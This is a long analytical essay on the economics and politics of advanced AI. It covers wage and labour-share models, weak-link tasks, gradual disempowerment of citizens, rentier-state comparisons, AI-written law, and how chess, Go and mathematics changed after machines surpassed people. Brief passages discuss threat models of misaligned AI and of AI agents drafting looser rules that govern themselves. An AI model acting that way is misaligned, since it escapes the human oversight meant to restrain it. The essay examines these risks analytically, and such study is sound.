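Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how automation could advance from today's partly automated economy. They break jobs into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, technology steadily raises the limit of what machines can do. Machines eventually become able to do every task if there is a maximum complexity to human tasks, but not if there are always harder ones.

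The brain's finite computing capacity suggests a maximum complexity for the tasks people can do. The definition of superintelligence also implies a maximum for intellectual work, or at least that machines can do nearly all of it. New kinds of jobs wouldn't necessarily help workers. Korinek and Suh give the example of prompt engineering, which AI created but which consists of old tasks such as reading, writing and judging a result. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles near 60% when enough new human tasks appear to offset automation and near 40% when none do, so the forecast depends on an assumption about whether machines can do the new tasks.

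In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can collapse before machines can do everything. The model starts with 4.6 units of capital (machines) for each unit of labour, and machines can do 61% of tasks. Production needs every task, so output is highest when machines and people are spread evenly across them. Machines make up 4.6 of the 5.6 units, so they would ideally do 82% of tasks. People are scarce and earn a premium until machines can do that share. Beyond that point, there are too few machines for all the tasks they can do, so people do some of those tasks too and earn only what a machine would.

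Building more machines delays that point. With 99 units of capital per unit of labour, it would come when 99% of tasks are automated. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. The table applies Korinek and Suh's long-run formula, with the numbers from their simulations, to the case where hard tasks never run out.

| Share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
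|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 18% | none |
| More than 18% | wages fall to what a machine earns |

The growth rates are so high because, in the simulations, a fully automated economy produces output worth half its capital every year. The numbers are less believable than the overall pattern, in which automation raises wages up to a point and then lowers them.

Rich countries may still be at the stage where automation raises wages. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that further automation should raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries. They attribute 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. If they are right, wage growth over the next few years would be weak evidence about wages after machines can do everything.

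If the hard tasks run out, wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation where this takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. In one where it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Wages also collapse after a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of hard tasks, but they begin to recover around year nine.

With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the wage falls to a little over a third of its starting level. This doesn't contradict Restrepo's proof that workers would be no worse off than in a world without machines, because workers in Korinek and Suh's model would earn exactly the same reduced wage if there were no machines at all.

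Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. When a resource in fixed supply earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even though hard tasks never run out. When machines also automate research, technology improves so fast that wages eventually rise sharply, although the labour share keeps shrinking. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two extensions, so their model does not determine whether wages end up high or low.

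### Tasks that hold back the whole

A few tasks that only people can do might be worth a great deal. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links, because an economy that can't do without them is limited by whichever ones it does worst. If tasks making up a share s of GDP became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

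(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. Infinitely productive AI for half of all labour, or a third of GDP, would then raise GDP by only about 18%. At a σ of 0.75, GDP would more than triple. The calculation also leaves out any gain from moving the displaced workers to the remaining tasks, so the 18% is probably too low even if σ is right.

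Workers' share of income depends on whether any weak links remain, meaning tasks that still need people. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still be calming dementia patients through confused nights, running kindergarten classes and rewiring old buildings for decades. If people keep a small fraction of tasks forever, the labour share eventually approaches 100%, because machine output becomes so abundant that it is worth almost nothing compared with the human part. If machines take over every task, the labour share falls to zero.

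Nobody can tell from past data which of these will happen. Jones and Tonetti modeled three illustrative cases, in which 3% of tasks stay human, none do, or the share is somewhere in between. When they assumed that AI continues historical trends, growth was indistinguishable across the three for about 75 years. During that time, an economy that will eventually not need workers could look like one where workers end up with nearly all the income.

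The estimates of speed are also shaky because they rely on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks firms automated and when. In the March 2026 version, which Jones and Tonetti label preliminary, growth approaches 10% by 2040 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. A July reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), puts growth in their fastest scenario at 13%, which suggests that they have revised the figure. The reply's author expects at least 30%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to disagreement about how much weak links matter.

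Physical work is the obvious candidate for a lasting weak link. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing and moving, which people find easy, can take machines far more computing than arithmetic or logic. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this to Restrepo's economic model and finds that workers keep a positive share of income indefinitely if some essential physical task is impossible to automate or if computing stops growing. If automating the task only requires a lot of computing, growing computing power eventually makes it practical. A superintelligence would presumably also be good at designing robots, so physical work seems more likely to delay the decline in workers' share of income than to prevent it.

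Electricians could benefit if AI automates cognitive work before robots automate physical work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, describes scenarios up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Wages in office, sales, professional and management jobs end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other jobs end up 34% higher. The scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten workers in those other jobs.

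### Work that people want from a person

The ceiling on wages disappears if buyers won't accept a machine at any price. Restrepo doubts they would refuse for long. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks who would insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked "the human touch".

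This is persuasive when people care mainly about the result. It is less persuasive for sport, where Thompson and colleagues point out that the human struggle is much of what spectators pay for. The same is true of testimony, since a machine could describe a flood to schoolchildren more vividly than a survivor could, but would not have lived through it. An apology or a visit from a friend also loses its point if a machine provides it. However, few people could make a living from testimony, and most people don't pay for visits from friends.

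Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which society might reserve for humans even after machines can do them. These jobs may be less secure than they look. Defendants might object to human judges if AI judges were clearly fairer, and a robot priest might become hard to tell from a human. Such jobs would therefore depend partly on people being able to check that a human did the work.

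Evidence on whether buyers will pay more for human work is mixed. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which people judged identical artworks more skilful and valuable when the label credited a human. According to *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, the bias persisted even when AI had only assisted a human artist. But in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI, and measured how much money or work they would give up to finish reading it. People rated the AI-labelled story lower, yet they would give up about as much to finish it and spent about as long reading. This suggests that asking people whether they prefer human writing is a poor way to estimate demand for it.

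The economist Alex Imas is more optimistic. In *What will be scarce?*, he argues that as machines make goods cheap, people will spend more on a "relational sector" of care, teaching, hospitality, art and similar work, where the human is part of what they are buying. In one of his experiments, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-made print by 21%. In another, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that others, chosen at random, could not have it.

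These results show that people value exclusivity, and that AI involvement weakens it. But exclusivity doesn't require human labour. A house with the only view of a lake is also exclusive, and the extra money people pay for the view goes to the landowner.

Imas also notes that rich households spend disproportionately on dining out, entertainment and education. A commenter on the essay, apparently the economist Philip Trammell, replied that this was already true in the Dark Ages. People have become hundreds of times richer since then and still spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because people kept inventing other things to buy. I think this is a good objection to predicting future spending from what the rich buy today, and a superintelligence would invent new products much faster. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, but expects it to stay substantial.

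Human work could pay well even if people spent only a small share of their income on it. If average income rose to $1 million a year and 3% of it went to work done by humans, that would come to $30,000 per person.

### Income without a role

These models mostly track wages and output, not whether people are needed. In Restrepo's economy with a labour share of 1%, output would fall by only 1% if everyone stopped working. Restrepo raises the options of taxing the owners of computing to pay everyone a universal income and of treating computing as a public resource. Under either policy, people could be far richer than today without doing anything the economy depended on. He concludes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working now, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

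By "missed" he means missed by the economy. If a daughter stopped visiting her father in a care home, he might miss her a great deal, but GDP would not change. She is still needed in the sense that his care would be worse without her. The models don't measure how many people would have a role like hers, because they count only paid work.

A government could also preserve jobs by limiting automation. Korinek and Suh simulate a planner who does this from year 14 to keep wages growing as fast as possible. Wages then rise exponentially instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had. If the aim were only to give people an income, automating and sharing the proceeds would sacrifice far less output. The policy makes sense only if work is valuable for another reason, such as the purpose or bargaining power it gives people. Studies of people without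 jobs are better evidence about purpose than any of these models.

Sharing the proceeds requires human owners to tax. All of these models treat AI as capital that earns money for people, so none covers a case where machines control resources for their own ends. They also assume competitive markets, in which workers receive the value of what they add. Thompson and colleagues warn that extreme inequality could give the shareholders of AI companies overwhelming political power, and workers might then receive less than the value they add.

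## Theories of political influence when states and firms no longer need people

Restrepo suggests taxing the owners of computing to give everyone an income, but this requires a government that wants to do it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would still want to once they no longer needed the people they were paying. They start their theory of gradual disempowerment by explaining why governments, companies and cultures have served people fairly well so far.

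### Why institutions have had to serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed protects people even where nobody can vote. A dictator needs soldiers, police officers and tax collectors, any of whom may refuse an order, so he can't do too much harm to the families they come from. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their populations. States had a reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they needed motivated soldiers.

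Companies need people as customers as well as workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and most consumers have money to spend because they work. Harmful ideas have also depended on people, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such a belief going whatever happened to the humans who held it. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney became part of the training data for later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

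People could lose influence without anyone intending it. A company that keeps its human managers may lose to one that replaces them with AI, and a country that keeps its human military analysts may fear falling behind its rivals. Officials may also prefer AI systems because these systems don't take bribes or build a following of their own.

### A state that lives on AI taxes

The government of an imaginary country collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on workers' wages and purchases. Educating a child costs this government $150,000, and the child later pays $400,000 in tax, so even a government that cared nothing for children would build schools. If everyone stopped working and shopping for a month, the treasury would lose almost $7 billion.

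AI then replaces most of the workforce. The government raises taxes on AI firms, pays every citizen an income and ends up no poorer, but only $5 billion of its yearly revenue now comes from people. Educating a child no longer pays for itself. If nobody worked or shopped for a month, the treasury would lose about $400 million. If four equally large AI firms supply the other $95 billion, any one of them can threaten to move abroad and take $2 billion a month with it, almost five times what the treasury would lose if all the citizens stopped working and shopping.

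The government will probably listen to the firm, which can also spend its profits on lobbying and on influencing what people read and watch. This is how losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. Paying citizens an income solves one problem but creates what Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. The government used to depend on citizens for revenue, but citizens would now depend on the government for income, and it could stop paying anyone who protests.

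Even if citizens still have the vote, an election changes the government only if the loser leaves office. A loser who refuses to leave has always needed soldiers and officials willing to help. Automated security forces would not refuse an order to keep the loser in power unless somebody had designed them to.

### The comparison with oil states

No government gets most of its money from taxing AI yet, but some get most of theirs from sources like oil instead of from taxing their population. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI, makes this comparison, but wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman, as well as Venezuela, live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries with extensive public services. The Gulf monarchies are better examples of states that provide for people without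 giving them much say, so the useful question is whether oil money reduces people's influence.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, found no tendency for resource wealth to block democracy, contrary to many earlier studies. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over periods reaching back as far as 1800, so that permanent differences between countries would not distort the result. According to a Council on Foreign Relations post on the paper, many versions of the analysis even suggested a "resource blessing".

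In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries, and oil had no clear effect on democracy. Governments then nationalized the industry or negotiated much better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of those that produced at least $500 of oil per person a year.

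This fits the theory well, because oil seems to have mattered only once the money went to governments. But much else changed around 1980, and other reasons may explain why the wave of democratization in Latin America and Eastern Europe didn't reach the oil states. The finding is also about why dictatorships lasted, so it doesn't show that oil money makes democracies decay. Canada and the United States were already significant oil producers in 1960, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. A rich democracy that comes to depend on AI taxes may turn out more like Norway than like Saudi Arabia. But Norway still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, so even the most encouraging example doesn't show what happens when a government needs almost nobody.

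Experiments have tested one link in the argument, the idea that people watch a government more closely when it spends their taxes. de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *On Revenues and Accountability*, told representative samples of Ghanaians and Ugandans about money their government was due to receive. The amount was always the same, but some heard that it came from taxes and others from oil or foreign aid. The researchers then invited them to sign anti-corruption petitions, send text messages and donate to groups that monitor the government. About half signed or donated, and the source of the money made no difference. More than 500 members of parliament also saw little difference between the sources. This may be because people regard oil and aid as belonging to them too, or because they barely notice value-added tax, which is hidden in prices.

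Being taxed may have more effect than hearing about taxes. *The participation dividend of taxation* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 356 neighbourhoods in a large Congolese city to have a property tax campaign or not. Only 11.6% of owners in the taxed neighbourhoods paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Even so, residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend town hall meetings or submit evaluations of the government, an increase of 31%. Visits from tax collectors seem to make people take more interest in the state, and a state funded by taxes on AI would have less reason to send collectors.

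These experiments mostly measure whether citizens make demands, while the theory is more about whether governments have to listen. The governments of Ghana, Uganda and Congo also still need their citizens in many other ways. According to an older theory that de la Cuesta and colleagues summarize, rulers bargain with whoever owns assets that can leave the country. Unlike an oil field, an AI firm might leave, so taxing AI firms could still lead to representation, but for the firms rather than for citizens.

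### Who would hold the power

The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Kulveit and colleagues in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, asking when humans were ever in control. He notes that an individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against her, but that societies rarely unite against anyone except serious criminals. He sees no reason to think AIs would collude against people, since American and Chinese systems are unlikely to collude even with each other, and he expects "checks and balances forever".

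But the theory doesn't require collusion. American farmers replaced their horses with tractors without coordinating. A person is also safer than her own bargaining power suggests, because the state needs the workers, taxpayers and soldiers around her. That protection would be much weaker if the state needed nobody. Cowen's better point is that cheap AI might leave ownership widely spread. If most people earned their living from AI systems they owned, the government would have to tax them, so they would keep some of their leverage.

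*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, argues that people who own capital would be fine, because income that no longer goes to wages would go to them. Heads of government and of AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to coordinate. Unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what people want, the likely result is a small group with enormous power. The essay's guess is that aligned AI disempowering *everyone* is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

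This seems right about the people at the top, but it is little comfort to anyone else. Citizens of the imaginary country lose their leverage whether AI or a few hundred shareholders make the firms' decisions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that wealth may not protect even the owners, and cite the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example is better evidence that power can pass from one group to another than that everyone could lose it.

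Voters might direct aligned systems too. The essay suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues propose something similar. Such an AI could explain bills to citizens and help them organize, but it would not by itself give the government a reason to do what they ask. Pensioners are better evidence that votes alone can give people influence. Most no longer work, so they can't strike, but politicians court them because they turn out to vote. However, pensioners have allies among workers who expect to draw a pension one day, so their example doesn't show how people would fare if nobody worked.

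People might also fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that every feedback loop in the theory worsens the loss of influence, although people who see such a loss coming usually organize against it. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives. This is a good objection to the idea that society would drift into powerlessness without resisting, but resistance works best while people can still strike and governments still need their taxes.

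How much time people would have therefore matters. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow problem can wait, because people will understand it better once it has begun. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how waiting could fail. Institutions come to treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI, and people get less practice at judging those decisions. Eventually people can no longer contest them even if they want to. For a related reason, *Position* urges governments to pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

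### Whether institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, but critics have objected that this may already be false. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States. After accounting for the views of the rich and of organized interest groups, they found that average citizens had little or no independent influence on the outcome.

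The theory can survive this objection because it requires only that dependence on people does some good now, so that losing it would make things worse. Gilens and Page's result might even support it. If voters have so little influence, something other than the vote may explain why Americans still get schools, roads and pensions. One possible explanation is that the state needs productive citizens. Another is that rich and average Americans want many of the same things. The objection is a bigger problem for proposed remedies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest regulation, progressive taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic processes, which all rely on governments that can still be made to act for the public.

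### Law that AI agents use and write

A tax on AI firms depends on whoever writes, interprets and enforces the law behind it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to do all three, and also to sign contracts and go to court as part of their own tasks. Some of this has begun. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written, and some US federal judges have used AI to help research and draft opinions. The United Arab Emirates has indicated that it will use AI to draft national laws.

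People often accept laws they dislike because of who made them, such as a parliament they can vote out. Kolt argues that AI lawmaking challenges any theory that bases law's legitimacy on its human origins. AI drafting alone may change less than it seems, since legislators have long voted on bills that their staff wrote. But if every legislator has to ask an AI what a bill would do, the bill's human origin becomes a formality. Kolt worries that rules might change too fast for anyone to know them, rest on reasoning that people can't follow, or demand precautions that no human could take. He thinks rules that adapted to each case in real time would be arbitrary power rather than law.

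Researchers in legal alignment want to design AI agents that obey the law, but the law restrains agents less if they also help write it. An agent that makes online transactions might draft looser rules for them. Kolt points to a mild existing case, the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models, which lists several Claude models among its authors. Good's machine, which was supposed to tell people how to keep it under control, raises the same problem of circularity.

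Enforcement could change even if the laws stayed the same. Police miss most minor offences and ignore others, but AI agents might detect and punish nearly all of them. Kolt fears that this would make civil disobedience impossible, and that people who wanted to challenge a law in court might be punished before they could do so.

Some legal scholars would give AI agents the right to own property and make contracts, arguing that agents who gain from trading with people have a reason to keep the peace. Kolt warns that this could backfire, as it partly did with corporations, which used their legal rights to shape the law in their favour. Corporations, and the courts and agencies that regulate them, have at least always needed human employees.

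### Observations that would test the theory

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. These metrics would measure how far AI has replaced people, but not whether people lost influence as a result. For example, a country could automate its tax office and become more responsive to citizens by answering letters that staff used to leave unanswered.

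*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, suggests a smaller-scale sign that researchers could look for now. If teams of people and AI produced work that expressed different values from work by people alone, and outcompeted it, economically and culturally important work could drift away from what people value.

A stronger test would compare countries that are equally automated but fund their governments differently, much as Andersen and Ross compared oil producers with other states. The theory would gain support if governments that relied on AI taxes cut schooling, restricted protest and ignored public opinion more than governments that still taxed most of their citizens. Evidence against it would be a government that relied on AI firms for nearly all its revenue, yet repeatedly sided with voters against those firms and left office when it lost an election.

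A few years without democratic decline would not show that people can keep their political influence once states and firms no longer need them. Mexico was producing significant amounts of oil by 1918, but oil's effect on democracy appeared only around 1980, after governments had taken control of the revenue.

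## Chess, Go and mathematics after machines surpassed people

Machines have already surpassed some groups of people at what they do best. Chess players have lived with this for 29 years and Go players for ten. Mathematicians began to face it in 2026, and mathematics is the only one of the three fields whose results the rest of the world uses.

### Chess since Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Chess programs kept improving, and a free one on a phone can now beat any human player. People who only wanted to find the best moves would have had little reason to keep playing.

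Chess has grown a great deal since machines surpassed people. According to Chess.com's *Chess Stats* page, the site had one million members in 2010, 10 million in 2014 and 100 million in 2022. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) reports the latest milestone. These figures count accounts, and many members rarely play. The site hosts 15 to 20 million games on a typical day, so at most 40 million members can be playing that day, and probably far fewer, because people often play several games. Some of the growth also comes from existing players moving online. Still, if being weaker than machines put people off chess, the effect should be visible by now.

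The best human players can still earn money and attract an audience. Magnus Carlsen won $250,000 in 2025, when chess first appeared at the Esports World Cup, though one prize doesn't show how ordinary professionals are doing. Defector's *It's Time To Find Out If Gukesh Dommaraju Is Still A Champion* (2026) previews the current world championship in Geneva, a 14-game match between Gukesh and Javokhir Sindarov. ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026) describes the official broadcast's AI estimates of each player's winning chances and a tool that predicts the next move. Such predictions are interesting only if viewers care what the human will do, since a program could show them a better move.

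Euronews' *Gen Z grandmasters fight for historic world chess championship crown* (2026) presents the two players competing for the title as members of Generation Z. Both were born after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, so they have never known a world in which a human was clearly the best chess player, yet they made chess their career. Young people can therefore build an identity around something machines do better. But nobody ever needed chess moves the way patients need diagnoses, so neither player had to accept becoming less useful.

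### Lee Sedol and the players who carried on

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. The game has so many possible continuations that computers lagged behind professionals for almost two decades after Deep Blue. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

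The gap between Go programs and the best human players soon became very large. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) compares their Elo ratings, which measure how likely one player is to beat another. No human has been rated above 3,900, while a later program, AlphaGo Zero, reached 5,185. If both ratings are on the same scale, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

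Lee at first reacted by working harder. He told reporters in 2016 that AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and realize that he had to study Go more. In November 2019, at 36, he retired, telling the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. Being the best human player was apparently not enough for him. His age may also have contributed, since many top professionals are past their peak at 36.

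Most of Lee's colleagues seem to have felt differently. Beheim, whose database contains 31,559 games by 1,852 human players between 2016 and 2024, calls superhuman programs a boon to Go. Lee's defeat made the game famous, and anyone can now study with a program stronger than every professional.

### Whether people played better

Professional Go players have recorded their games for centuries, so researchers can measure how superhuman programs affected their play. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each position, they had the superhuman program KataGo choose its own move and estimate how often its move and the professional's would lead to a win. They scored the professional's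 move as 100% minus the difference between the two win rates. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the professional's 52%, the professional's move scores 97%.

They measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in the database contained. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new sequence comes at move 10 scores 50.

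The quality of professional Go players' moves had hardly changed in 66 years. After 2016 it rose sharply, and games began to depart earlier from previously played sequences of moves. The table gives Shin and colleagues' estimates in percentage points of winning chance, relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| The first new move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
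| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 points per move would give a professional about 18 points over an opponent who still played as people did before 2016.

The table also shows that new moves improved most. They used to be 0.6 points worse than other moves on average and are now about 0.1 points worse. Because they are still slightly worse, the paper's title goes a little beyond the evidence when it says that AI can improve decisions *by* increasing novelty. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement.

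Memorizing the machine's moves does not seem to fully explain the players' improvement. About 40% of the professionals' moves match KataGo's choice, but Shin and colleagues still found the improvement after removing them. They also found it in moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 about 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before.

A natural experiment gives better evidence than timing alone that AI was responsible for players' improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Beheim describes a similar pattern in chess, where skill rose noticeably after Deep Blue, especially among the young.

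People kept getting better after programs surpassed them, but this didn't make them more needed, since the improved professionals still lose to the programs.

### Whether everyone now plays alike

Players might improve by all adopting the same style. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) discusses a comparison of 300 years of human games with the moves chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves gradually came to match the program's more often, with a steep rise after 2017, when such a program became publicly available. The steep rise suggests copying, but the earlier increase came before players could copy the program, so they must have been discovering on their own the moves it would later choose.

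Beheim studied how much players resemble one another, rather than the machine, by looking at the first two moves of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. Players have tried 256 different pairs of opening moves, but eight pairs account for 90% of games. Because of this imbalance, he calculates the "effective number" of openings, which gives rare ones little weight. If two openings each made up half of all games, the effective number would be 2, but if one made up 90% and the other 10%, it would be only about 1.4.

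By this measure, variety reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo, and rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. Players changed their openings abruptly around 2018, but the pace of change returned to normal within a few years, and no new family of openings appeared. Beheim links the earlier loss of variety to many small groups of players merging into a few large ones, which let everyone settle on the same ideas.

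The first two moves are a coarse measure of style, although moves three to five show the same brief disruption. The result is also compatible with that of Shin and colleagues, because a game can begin conventionally and still become novel by move 15. So far there is little sign that AI has made human Go uniform. The machines' moves match human tradition more than many people expected, even when the machines learned without any human games.

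### Mathematics in 2026

Klowden and Tao wrote in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (March 2026) that a completely autonomous AI could not yet resolve deep mathematical conjectures. They warned that new advances might overtake their claims, and this one was out of date about two months later.

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a flat plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* reports that many mathematicians consider this the first major breakthrough by an AI. *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in July, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture with an equation short enough for a tweet. The conjecture held that any polynomial transformation that passes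 a standard test for being reversible near every point can be reversed everywhere by other polynomials.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a perfectly smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the equations break down, if a smooth external force acts on it. It does not cover a fluid without such a force. According to Aaronson, the 166-page proof cost at least $15 million in computing, and a week later probably no human had read and understood it. It built on an approach by human mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and there is a dispute about who else deserves credit.

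On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes 63% of them as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Of the 372, 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. The hypothesis makes a precise claim about the pattern of the prime numbers and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

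In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them in their titles and abstracts, and counted how many have been solved.

| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

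Thirty-two of the 100 most-discussed problems were solved in six months, more than were solved between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples make up only a fifth of AI's results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade, although some mathematicians had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding them.

Binder estimates that a successful solution used about $110 of computing on average, leaving out exceptions such as Navier–Stokes. He assumes that a person would need at least 0.37 years of full-time work, the effort behind a typical paper. In Restrepo's model, people can't earn more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Someone who only proved such theorems would then earn at most $300 a year, or about $3,000 if each success also had to pay for ten failures. Binder's figures are very uncertain, but proving theorems would pay a salary only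 if they were wrong by a large factor.

The benefit to the rest of the world is less clear. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But he thinks judging them by direct use misses how mathematics works, because people who understood the new ideas could do many things with them, some practical. Other fields depend on mathematics, but they can take decades to benefit from new results.

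### What mathematicians think is left for them

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Terence Tao, the field's best-known figure, described "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Howlett reports that he urged his colleagues to ask why they do mathematics. They had rarely needed to, because a hard proof used to establish a truth, deepen its author's understanding and show a hiring committee that the author was good, all at the same time. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Matt Baker argues that his profession had long used some of these as proxies for others. A committee can no longer infer from an excellent paper that its author is an excellent mathematician.

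The most common answer is that the purpose of mathematics was always human understanding. Bryna Kra, a mathematician at Northwestern University, told The Washington Post that a proof nobody understands doesn't become part of the literature. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the profession to move from an "ownership culture", in which standing comes from publishing a result first, towards understanding, judgement and communication. Under their proposal, departments would rely less on papers when hiring and more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, where candidates have to show what they know.

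Etingof and Gerovitch also give several reasons, some better than others, to expect that mathematicians will keep their jobs. People may go on wanting human teachers because people are social. Universities change slowly, and they generally cannot use endowments given for academic mathematics for anything else. An endowment could keep a professor employed for a century even if nobody would be worse off without her, so it protects her position without giving her a role. Etingof and Gerovitch also say that mathematicians will have to decide which questions matter most, but concede that AI may eventually do this better too.

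In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak finds reassurance in the fact that proving theorems has not always been the most prized activity in mathematics. Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians won jobs in equation-solving duels, and people remember Euclid more for organizing known results than for finding new ones. Barak expects teaching to become even more important, because people will need a good education to stay in control of powerful AI.

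He also thinks that people will be able to follow what AI discovers. Undergraduates can now learn quantum mechanics, which took brilliant people many years to develop, because later scientists found simpler ways to express it. AI could do the same for its own discoveries. *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, an essay from the summer of 2026, predicts instead that the frontier will move so far from elementary mathematics that nobody could reach it in a lifetime of study.

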